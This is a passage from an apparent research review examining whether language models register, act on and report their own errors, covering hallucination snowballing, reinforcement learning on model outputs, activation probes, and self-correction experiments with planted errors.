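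The horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if a one-hour horizon were too high by that factor, the true horizon would be 26 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of success under LeCun's formula falls to 50% after 69 tokens, and a task that takes a skilled person 26 minutes usually requires far more tokens than that.

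But these tasks don't test uninterrupted writing. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, while a model writing an essay has no such outside information. Newsroom America also reports weaker results where no automatic check exists. Models designed evaluations for METR, but its staff judged none of them useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. We would expect this if outside feedback accounts for much of the recovery. But companies have also concentrated their training on tasks with checkable answers, which could produce the same gap.

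### Whether one error causes the next

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) propose that models commit to an early mistake and then make further false claims to justify it. For example, a model might answer that 7,919 is not a prime number and then support this with the false equation 7 × 1,131 = 7,919. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer followed by a false explanation. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so missing knowledge can't fully explain those mistakes.

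*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a similar pattern in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. In the smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, with 8 billion, it was 2.85 times as likely. Some of this arises because a model that lacks information about a topic gets everything about it wrong. Among answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. A ratio also rises when errors after supported claims become rarer, so the higher ratios don't mean that larger models make more errors. Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so the ratios also don't prove that one error causes the next.

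To test whether an early error causes later ones, researchers have to change the early error and see what follows. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, did this with three models and 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are often obscure. They collected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. In each answer, they cut the text at the wrong fact, inserted the correct fact and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

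Two controls weaken this evidence for snowballing. When the researchers inserted a different wrong fact, later errors fell by about as much as when they inserted the correct one. Among the 97 comparable answers, 54.6% were free of later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the wrong one, a difference well within chance. When the researchers asked each question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases, so their errors did not come from keeping the answer consistent with an earlier mistake.

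Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations. A new fact, true or false, may interrupt a chain of claims built on the original, or the later errors may have been separate inventions that the new text happened to make less likely. The choice of cases may also have contributed, because the researchers picked answers that already had claims built on a wrong fact. Almost any change that made the models write a new continuation could therefore have lowered the error rate. A condition that kept the original wrong fact and changed only the wording would have shown how large this effect was, but the experiment did not include one.

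None of the 111 original answers included a correction. But a model that lacks the relevant fact has little basis for detecting its error, and a whole-sequence score learned from the same data would probably lack the fact too. The result also doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that the models they tested could recognize many of their own errors. A better test of snowballing would repeat the experiment with questions that each model answers correctly when asked them in isolation. The sample was also uneven, since 72 of the 111 answers came from one model with 7 billion parameters.

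There is also evidence that models recover from errors. He et al. (2021) studied how models continue text with inserted errors, and Sadi et al. summarize their finding as partial recovery. Arora et al. cite an earlier version of that work as a challenge to the importance of exposure bias. Partial recovery is compatible with an excess error of 39%, which leaves room for considerable recovery. For example, a model can return to fluent, relevant prose after a damaged sentence but continue to rely on a false date.

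A model's architecture also affects how strongly it relies on a false statement. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement among true ones and asked about it. They compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which isn't one, using pairs of similar size trained on the same text. At 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 648 of 666 cases and Mamba in 186. At 2.8 billion, the figures were 650 and 566. Both families normalize at every token, so normalization can't explain the difference. However, the prompt included examples that asked for answers based only on the text, so the models were partly following instructions when they repeated the falsehood.

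### Training on the model's own output

According to premise 3 of the argument against next-token normalization, a model sees only prefixes from the data during training. This is true of teacher forcing, but current models are also trained with reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model generates complete answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The prefixes therefore come from the model's own output, including its mistakes.

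Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 418" in several attempts at a problem. In most of them it continues with 418 and fails, but in one it checks the product, changes it to 408 and gets the right answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers then raises the probability of the correcting tokens, given a prefix that contains the mistake. The model learns to recover from its own error without any change to the softmax function. If it never makes such a correction during training, there is no correction to reinforce, although training can still teach it to avoid writing 418.

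Foster and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this kind of practice can help. They construct two-step tasks in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to repair. A program that learns only from recordings needs a lot of data to imitate the first move, while one that can try the task and ask the expert what to do next needs only a few attempts, because it can learn the repair instead. They call the example somewhat contrived, but a difficult calculation with an easy check has the same structure.

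Developers also train on a model's own output when they distil a large model into a smaller one, training the small model to match the large one's probabilities. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) note in *DISTILLLENS* that a small model trained on a fixed set of texts never encounters its own incorrect output. Having the small model write the texts while the large model supplies the probabilities reduces the mismatch, but generating the texts slows training. The procedure resembles DAgger with the large model as the expert. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, use a version that needs less computation. They sample four possible next tokens from the small model at each position and train it to match the large model's predictions after each. Developers can also add training texts in which a writer corrects a mistake, or use energy-based fine-tuning, which compares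 the model's texts with real ones.

Premise 3 is therefore false for most current models, but the underlying problem remains. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A reward for the final answer also doesn't identify which step was wrong. An attempt that reaches the right answer without correcting a false line can earn the same reward as one that finds and fixes the error.

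## What a model's activations reveal about its errors

A model can reliably correct its false lines only if something inside it differs between false lines and true ones. Premise 4 of the argument against next-token normalization, that a model does not represent what its output probabilities cannot express, casts doubt on whether such a difference exists. Researchers can check this premise by examining the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of a transformer produces at every token. Anyone with access to the model can record them.

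### Why next-token training can reward tracking errors

People write different things after a mistake than after a correct step. Someone who has written "17 × 24 = 418" may cross it out, or get a strange total a few lines later. A model that detects the error will better predict the text that follows, so training can reward error detection even though nobody has labelled the errors.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studies a transformer that saw only the tokens produced by a random process with three hidden states. A linear formula could still recover from the transformer's activations how likely each hidden state was, given the tokens so far. If an error changes what a writer is likely to write next, "the writer has just made an error" is a hidden state of the same kind.

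In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to truth. They propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so that a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. In a collection of annotated articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label means that the event did not happen according to the article, so this is only indirect evidence about false claims.

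They then made artificial texts that each state two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. With probability *ρ* both facts are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that checks the first fact knows how far to trust its memory for the second. If there are very many possible answers, the check lowers the average loss on the second fact by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

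Learning whether a text is true provides one bit of information when half the texts are false and about 0.08 bits when 1% are, so the reward for checking is small when falsehoods are rare. A one-layer transformer trained on texts of which 1% were false still learned to check. It memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches and began to separate true texts from false ones after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the check operates in a simplified version of this network. The network computes the expected answer and subtracts the answer in its input. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains and makes the prediction of the second fact more confident. If they don't match, the probabilities for the second fact are spread more evenly. The next-token probabilities sum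 to one in both cases, but their spread reflects whether the first fact matched the expected answer.

The pattern also appears in a real model, Meta's open Llama 3 8B, where a linear classifier separated true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. The correct ending of a factual statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations towards the average for true sentences tended to make the correct ending more likely again, so the model's predictions depend on this information. "True" here means consistent with most of the training data, so a popular myth could count as true.

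When the artificial texts contained no falsehoods, the fully trained network never learned to separate true from false. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports signs of error detection in models trained only on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. These solutions define one quantity after another, and the models sometimes began to define a quantity that they could not yet calculate. A probe of the activations right after the quantity's name detected about 60% of these mistakes. This is likely because writing correct solutions already requires working out which quantities are ready to calculate, and the same information reveals a wrong choice.

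### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations at a chosen token and layer, and label each case right or wrong. They then fit a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* in the formula

$$p(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

where **h** is the vector of activations. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers have to measure it on new questions, because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels at all.

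A probe's high score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, or even that the information concerns the error. If most of the wrong answers are to questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe could succeed by recognizing a mention of 2025. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, warns that probing studies often have this flaw and rarely compare their probes with classifiers that see only the question.

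Activations contain only information that the text determines, because the model computes them from the text by fixed rules. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. A probe can still be useful, since it gets the results of the model's computation with little extra computation of its own. But whether the activations reveal more than the text depends on how capable the reader of the text is.

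### Predicting the model's verdict on its own answer

In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions, got 75.5% right, and stated its confidence in each answer. It then received each question with its own answer in a new prompt, replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer. It confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

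The researchers compared three predictors of how the model will treat its wrong answers: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's stated confidence, and a probe on the activations at the line break directly after the answer. The table gives AUROCs for wrong answers only, and its last column covers only those that the model changed.

| Predictor | Whether the model flags the answer | Whether it changes the answer | Whether the new answer is right |
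|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Activations after the answer | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly different values for the first two figures in the first column (0.53 and 0.70), but the ranking is the same. A classifier that used only the wording and length of the question and answer scored 0.56 at predicting the verdict over all answers, so the probe isn't relying only on surface features.

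The 0.96 measures how well the activations predict the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is true. Every answer in this comparison is wrong, so a perfect judge would flag them all and there would be no variation in the verdicts to predict. Over all questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. Token probabilities predicted correctness (0.76) as well as stated confidence did (0.74). The result therefore supports a second-order account, in which the verdict draws on more than the probabilities that produced the answer, but it doesn't show that the activations contain near-perfect information about the model's errors.

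The line break comes after the question and answer but before the request to check them, so the model's verdict is largely settled before anyone asks for one. To test whether these activations matter, Kumaran and colleagues obscured the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break about halfway through the network recovered around 74% of the model's lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A few layers later, restoring the last token of the prompt, directly before the verdict, recovered all of it. Restoring either of the two other tokens they tested after the answer had no effect.

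In an undamaged run, erasing the activations at the line break made no difference. At some layers, though, erasing the activations at both the line break and the last token of the answer did more harm than erasing those at the last token alone. The two positions seem to carry the same information, so the model can do without the activations at the line break as long as those at the last token are intact.

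The probe was much worse at predicting which errors the model could fix. It scored 0.61 on 856 wrong answers that the model changed, meaning it ranked a successful change above a failed one 61% of the time. The score rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 when the model judged wrong answers supplied by the researchers. But the model had answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe may mainly have predicted whether the model knew the answer.

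Kumaran and colleagues argue that their signal is not just question difficulty, because the probe's weights are almost perpendicular to those of a probe for how reliably the model answers the question. The angle is weak evidence, because directions that are far apart can have similar effects. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, Kazei found three directions between 50° and 81° apart, and shifting the activations along any of them turned most invented answers into the opening words of a refusal. Better evidence is that the probe still improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer when Kumaran and colleagues controlled for reliability, which they measured by sampling each question 20 times.

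### Errors in written reasoning

A trivia answer is only a few tokens long, while a mathematical solution has more room for errors that are visible only when it is read as a whole. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's complete written solution would reach the right answer. They trained on 100 competition problems and tested on 200 others. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five sampled solutions, 0.68 for the probability of the whole solution, and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

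The AUROCs varied widely across the nine models tested. They come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the probe on part of the 100 training problems and tests it on the rest.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 |
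| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.70 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76% | 0.88 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models make fewer but less systematic errors, which are harder to separate. Another explanation is possible. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only about half as many problems as the 7-billion one, although larger models are normally better at mathematics. Some of its "wrong" solutions may have reached the length limit or ended in a form that the grading program couldn't read. A probe would easily recognize an unfinished solution.

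*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) limited solutions to 224 tokens and counted 60.6% of them as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions with a readable answer were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token run would partly have learned to predict which solutions would exceed the limit.

Problem difficulty could also explain Yuan and colleagues' results, because a probe that recognizes hard problems will often predict failure correctly. To control for this, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, wrong solutions scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. The difference was similar for two other models, but only 0.13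 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For DeepSeek-R1, right solutions scored higher, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal in four ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. The largest gain was 4 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter model, at a strength that cost the smaller model 6 points.
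- **Selection.** They sampled 12 solutions and kept the one that the probe rated best. For the smaller model it was right 62% of the time, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right 88% of the time.
- **Retrying.** Asking the models to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the solution really was wrong raised it by 1 point.
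- **Patching.** They inserted activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. This cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and a half-and-half blend cut it to zero.

The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The patching result only weakly supports this, because the transplant also carried over everything else the activations encoded about a different text. When the researchers subtracted only the error direction, the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed, but the larger model's rose from 33% to 47% on a small set of problems.

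A probe can select among finished solutions even if its signal has no causal effect, as long as it ranks right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. A probe that did this with an AUROC of 0.95 would have found many more of the correct solutions. The probe's failure at selection suggests that much of the 0.95 reflects differences between problems.

### How much is difficulty or visible text

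Kirin tested both explanations on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given a few facts and rules. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the final-answer line, but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore limited the probe to the first 48 tokens and used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

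Most of this advantage disappeared once the baseline accounted for question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, Kirin gave the baseline six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules. These facts and the token probabilities together reached 0.681, while the activations alone reached 0.683. Adding the activations to the baseline raised it to 0.734. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.053 runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero.

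A question's difficulty can't explain differences between two answers to it. Kirin tested the probe on 73 such pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of them. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 75% using only the text of the same 48 tokens. The probe may have been detecting haste. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs with this pattern correctly, but only 52% of the rest.

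Across questions, how the probe compared with text classifiers depended on the classifier and on how the answers were labeled. On Kirin's first set of questions, the word-frequency classifier scored 0.641, while DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.770, the same as the probe. When Kirin judged each answer by the first conclusion it stated, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe scored 0.777. The text therefore accounts for much of the signal, but these experiments don't show that it accounts for all of it.

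This also weakens Yuan and colleagues' claim that models conceal errors they have detected. Their evidence is that a probe on the first step of a solution scored 0.79, while a word-frequency classifier on the same text scored 0.59. A stronger text classifier might have closed that gap.

Kirin reports mixed results from attempts to use the signal. One probe read the reasoning up to the final-answer line. When the model could decline to answer and kept only the 70% of answers that this probe rated highest, 92.6% of them were right, compared with 88.4% when the ratings were based on length and token probabilities. Once several complete answers were available and the baseline included how far they agreed, the probe on the first 48 tokens added no measurable benefit. Kirin also tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, perturbed copies of the computation, extra loops for questions that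 a probe rated as hard, and a small amount of retraining. None reliably improved the answers.

How much the question matters also depends on the model. Kazei read the activations before the model began its answer and compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only information about the question. On a new set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best classifier. On obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse.

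For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two standard trivia sets, 5.7 times Qwen's advantage on one and 2.2 times on the other. When Kazei trained the Llama probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome remained. A larger Qwen model did not close the gap with Llama, so model size probably doesn't explain it. Kazei points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on the other models describe no such training. If this explains the difference, how well a model registers its own errors depends heavily on whether its training made that information useful.

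### What activations add to other evidence

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) first builds an error-detection baseline from easily obtained signals, without using activations. These are the question, the answer, its length and format, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated samples. The paper then adds a single score from a probe on the model's activations and measures how much the AUROC rises.

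In one task, the model had to recall the catalogue number of a software weakness or an attack technique from its description, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that wasn't in the catalogue. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe alone had an AUROC of 0.915, but adding it to the baseline raised the baseline's AUROC only from 0.971 to 0.975. The baseline left little room for improvement, partly because the same invented numbers could appear in both training and test data. For a Qwen model, a classifier given only the catalogue numbers in the answer scored 0.983.

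In the other task, Llama answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The baseline initially included only the text of the chosen option, and adding activations raised its score by 0.060. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues gave the baseline the full explanation, the gain fell to 0.039 because the baseline had improved. The probe alone still scored 0.79, slightly above the improved baseline's 0.77, even though that baseline also drew on repeated sampling.

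*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) made a similar comparison for predicting when a model will be misled by shortcuts in physics questions. Adding activations raised the combined score from 0.705 to 0.772, but with only 135 groups of questions, the interval for the gain just included zero.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Predicting that a solution is wrong is easier than finding where it went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues studied long solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the model continue each failed solution several times from each of many points and counted how often it reached the right answer. The fraction of correct answers estimates the chance of success from that point, which is similar to the chance of a valid ending in grammar-constrained decoding.

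They used these estimates to sort the failures into three types. In some, the model had almost no chance from the start. In others, which they call near misses, the model could still have reached the right answer until the end. In the rest, a single step ruined a solution that could still have succeeded, as when a sign error leads to pages of consistent but useless algebra.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right rated 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's ruined solutions as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. The gap narrowed but remained after the researchers controlled for difficulty, length and the initial chance of success. Consistent reasoning after the fatal step may look like good reasoning, which would make these errors hard to detect. A stricter cutoff would catch more of them but also reject more correct solutions.

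Across all solutions, this probe had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back over its work, scored 0.77 for the larger model and 0.78 for the smaller one.

The researchers also trained probes on the smaller model to locate the fatal step. They compared the probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length, since fatal steps tend to come late. The rule came within two steps of the fatal step 46.9% of the time, and the probes 46.3%. None of the ten training runs beat the rule. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training settings. On the larger model, the one kind of probe they tested did clearly worse than the rule.

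The activations may still contain the information despite these results. The labels came from as few as four continuations per point, so many of them may mark a step slightly before or after the fatal one. For about half of the solutions, the activations meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one.

A probe's design can also change its results. The probe trained on final answers scored a ruined solution higher than a near miss 76% of the time. Another probe, which was trained on estimated chances of success and also differed in several other ways, did so only 40% of the time. Both probes read the same layers of the same model, so we can't assume that a probe's ranking of errors is the model's own.

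### Where the studies conflict

The headline figures, which range from a gain of 0.004 to an AUROC of 0.96, measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues report 0.96 for predicting the verdict a model is about to give. Correctness is harder to predict because it also depends on facts the model may not have. Yuan and colleagues report 0.95 for predicting correctness, but they compared the probe with one simple alternative at a time and mixed easy problems with hard ones.

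The studies that added activations to a combined baseline agree more closely. The last column shows the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the activations closed.

| Study and task | Baseline | With activations | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Li and colleagues, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.808 | 17% |
| Kirin, logic questions | 0.681 | 0.734 | 17% |
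| *Confidence Without Cause*, physics shortcuts | 0.705 | 0.772 | 23% |

Seen this way, the gain of 0.004 is not unusually small, because the baseline was already close to perfect. But the intervals for the last two gains include zero, and the four tasks are too different for an average to mean much.

Findings differ more sharply on whether the signal influences what the model does. Restoring activations brought back most of Gemma's ability to judge its answers, and Ravfogel and colleagues could shift Llama towards correct facts, but neither Kirin nor Yuan and colleagues could make their models reason better. These results are compatible if the two kinds of experiment require different things of the model. A verdict or a familiar fact may already be present in the activations, so a small change can bring it out. Correctly solving a problem the model has just failed requires a calculation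 it hasn't done, and a signal that the old one was wrong doesn't supply it.

Premise 4 fails for short factual answers. Gemma's activations carried information about its wrong answers that the probabilities of those answers did not, and the model used that information when asked to judge an answer. It gave its judgment through an ordinary softmax, as the probability of writing Y or N. The evidence is weaker for long reasoning, where global errors matter most. Probes can often tell that a solution will fail, but much of their success comes from the difficulty of the problem and the visible text, and they are worst at recognizing solutions ruined by a single step.

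## Whether models act on and report their own errors

Information in a model's activations about an error is of little use if it doesn't affect what the model writes next. Researchers can study how a model responds to its mistakes without looking inside it, by checking whether it corrects them and whether it reports them.

### Reviewing an answer without help

The best-known early result is negative. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied "intrinsic" self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its context. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

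| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2 | School mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose to 84.3% under this method, because revision stopped once an answer was right. When the correct answers weren't used, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

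Part of the decline came from the wording of the request. One round of review lowered Llama 2's mathematics score to 43.5% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. Asking for problems may suggest to the model that problems exist. The decline is also not universal, since Gemma almost never changed a right answer in the 2026 trivia experiment.

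### What reasoning models do now

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, whose written solutions often contain phrases such as "Wait, let me check". These phrases are weak evidence that a model has corrected an error. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts how often words and phrases from a fixed list appear, including "hmm" and "actually", and warns that the count does not measure real revisions.

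Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked instead at whether the answer changed. They collected 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to mark every possible answer in each solution. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced one correct form of it with another, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

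These figures understate how often the models correct themselves, because many first answers were right and needed no correction. If 70% of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 3 points means it fixed a tenth of the wrong ones, after subtracting the right answers it made wrong. The method also misses corrections that come before the first answer. A model that writes 17 × 24 = 418, changes it to 408 two lines later and then solves the problem counts as right the first time.

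d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million solutions for changes of strategy partway through. They found them in about 6.3% of solutions, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. The changes did not become more common with training. This doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because models may do it mainly on problems they find hard. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

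The same researchers found that when the next-token probabilities in a model's first attempt were unusually spread out, asking the model to reconsider and try again raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by 8.41 points. So although the probabilities sum to one at every step, their spread can still indicate when a second attempt is worthwhile.

Error recovery contributes more to reasoning models' performance on some tasks than on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a model still reaches the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. On a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often. On one set of visual mathematics problems, both recovered about equally often, and the reasoning models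 did better because they made fewer logical errors.

Models still have trouble with long tasks. *LongReasonArena* (2025) examined the wrong solutions of QwQ, an open reasoning model. In 89.2% of them, the model explored too few alternatives or kept rechecking the same passage without changing anything. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often backtracking works.

### Planting an error

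When a model misses its own error, it may have failed to check or may lack the knowledge to see the problem. Researchers can control the error by planting one. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) does this by inserting a passage into the model's unfinished reasoning, as if the model had written it, and letting the model continue. It then compares the model's accuracy with and without the planted passage. If the model always recovered, its accuracy would not drop.

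Results vary widely between models. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found robust correction in a range of open models, including some not tuned for long reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the small model Qwen3-4B openly recovered from planted arithmetic errors in 42.7% of school problems and 81.9% of harder ones, far more often than the DeepSeek-R1 models.

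The R1 models often gave the right final answer despite the error, even on newly written problems that were not public, so memorized answers can't fully explain the result. The models may still have solved the problem afresh when they wrote the answer, without detecting the error. They also often answered correctly when the researchers hid the question, but the written reasoning may have repeated enough of the question for them to solve it.

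Models recovered from their own errors much less often than from planted ones. When the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's own reasoning on school problems ended in a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right about 11% of the time. In the other combinations of model and problem set, the figure was between zero and 9%. Planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 are usually in problems that the model can solve, while its own errors tend to occur in problems that it can't, so tests with planted errors probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use.

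### The same error in someone else's text

Planted errors are better suited to comparing conditions. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* puts the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement is in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

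$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own text}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's text}}$$

The blind spot is 0% if the model does equally well in both conditions and 100% if it never recovers from the error in its own text. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The two conditions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in whose error it is. The model has to write a reply after a user's message, but after "The answer is 3." in its own reply, the most natural next token is often the one that ends the reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position.

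Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The next table shows the share of problems that models got right after an error in their own text, averaged over three problem sets. Each Qwen3 row shows a single network that can run with or without reasoning. The DeepSeek row compares an ordinary model, V3, with the reasoning model R1.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary with "Wait" | Reasoning |
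|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The Qwen3 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that normalization prevents correction. The network and its softmax are the same in every column, yet adding one word raises the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.12 to 0.87.

However, "Wait" does not reliably lead a model to correct its errors. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) made models reconsider several times in a row. In some cases, the share of right answers rose from below 0.05 to nearly 1 within a few rounds, but in others it fell or stayed the same. Any improvement depends on what the model does after the word, which contains no information about whether there was an error.

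Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch, but it is far below what the headline figure might suggest. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Doubt that changes nothing

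A model can also express doubt and then continue anyway. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted stereotypes in a model's reasoning instead of arithmetic errors. In the paper's example, the model compares two candidates for chief executive, an "ambitious" man and a "supportive" woman. The planted reasoning begins with the claim that the job requires dominance, and the model continues from there.

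The models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, produced words such as "Wait" or "But" in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases. Even then, they usually continued the biased reasoning and gave a biased answer. They may have expressed doubt less often than these figures suggest, because "but" and "however" often introduce a further point in the same argument.

Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to "autoregressive inertia", meaning that the biased prefix compels the model to justify it. They did not test this explanation against others. A model would also continue in the same direction if it shared the stereotype or treated the opening as an instruction about what to argue. The explanation resembles the snowballing hypothesis and has the same gap in its evidence.

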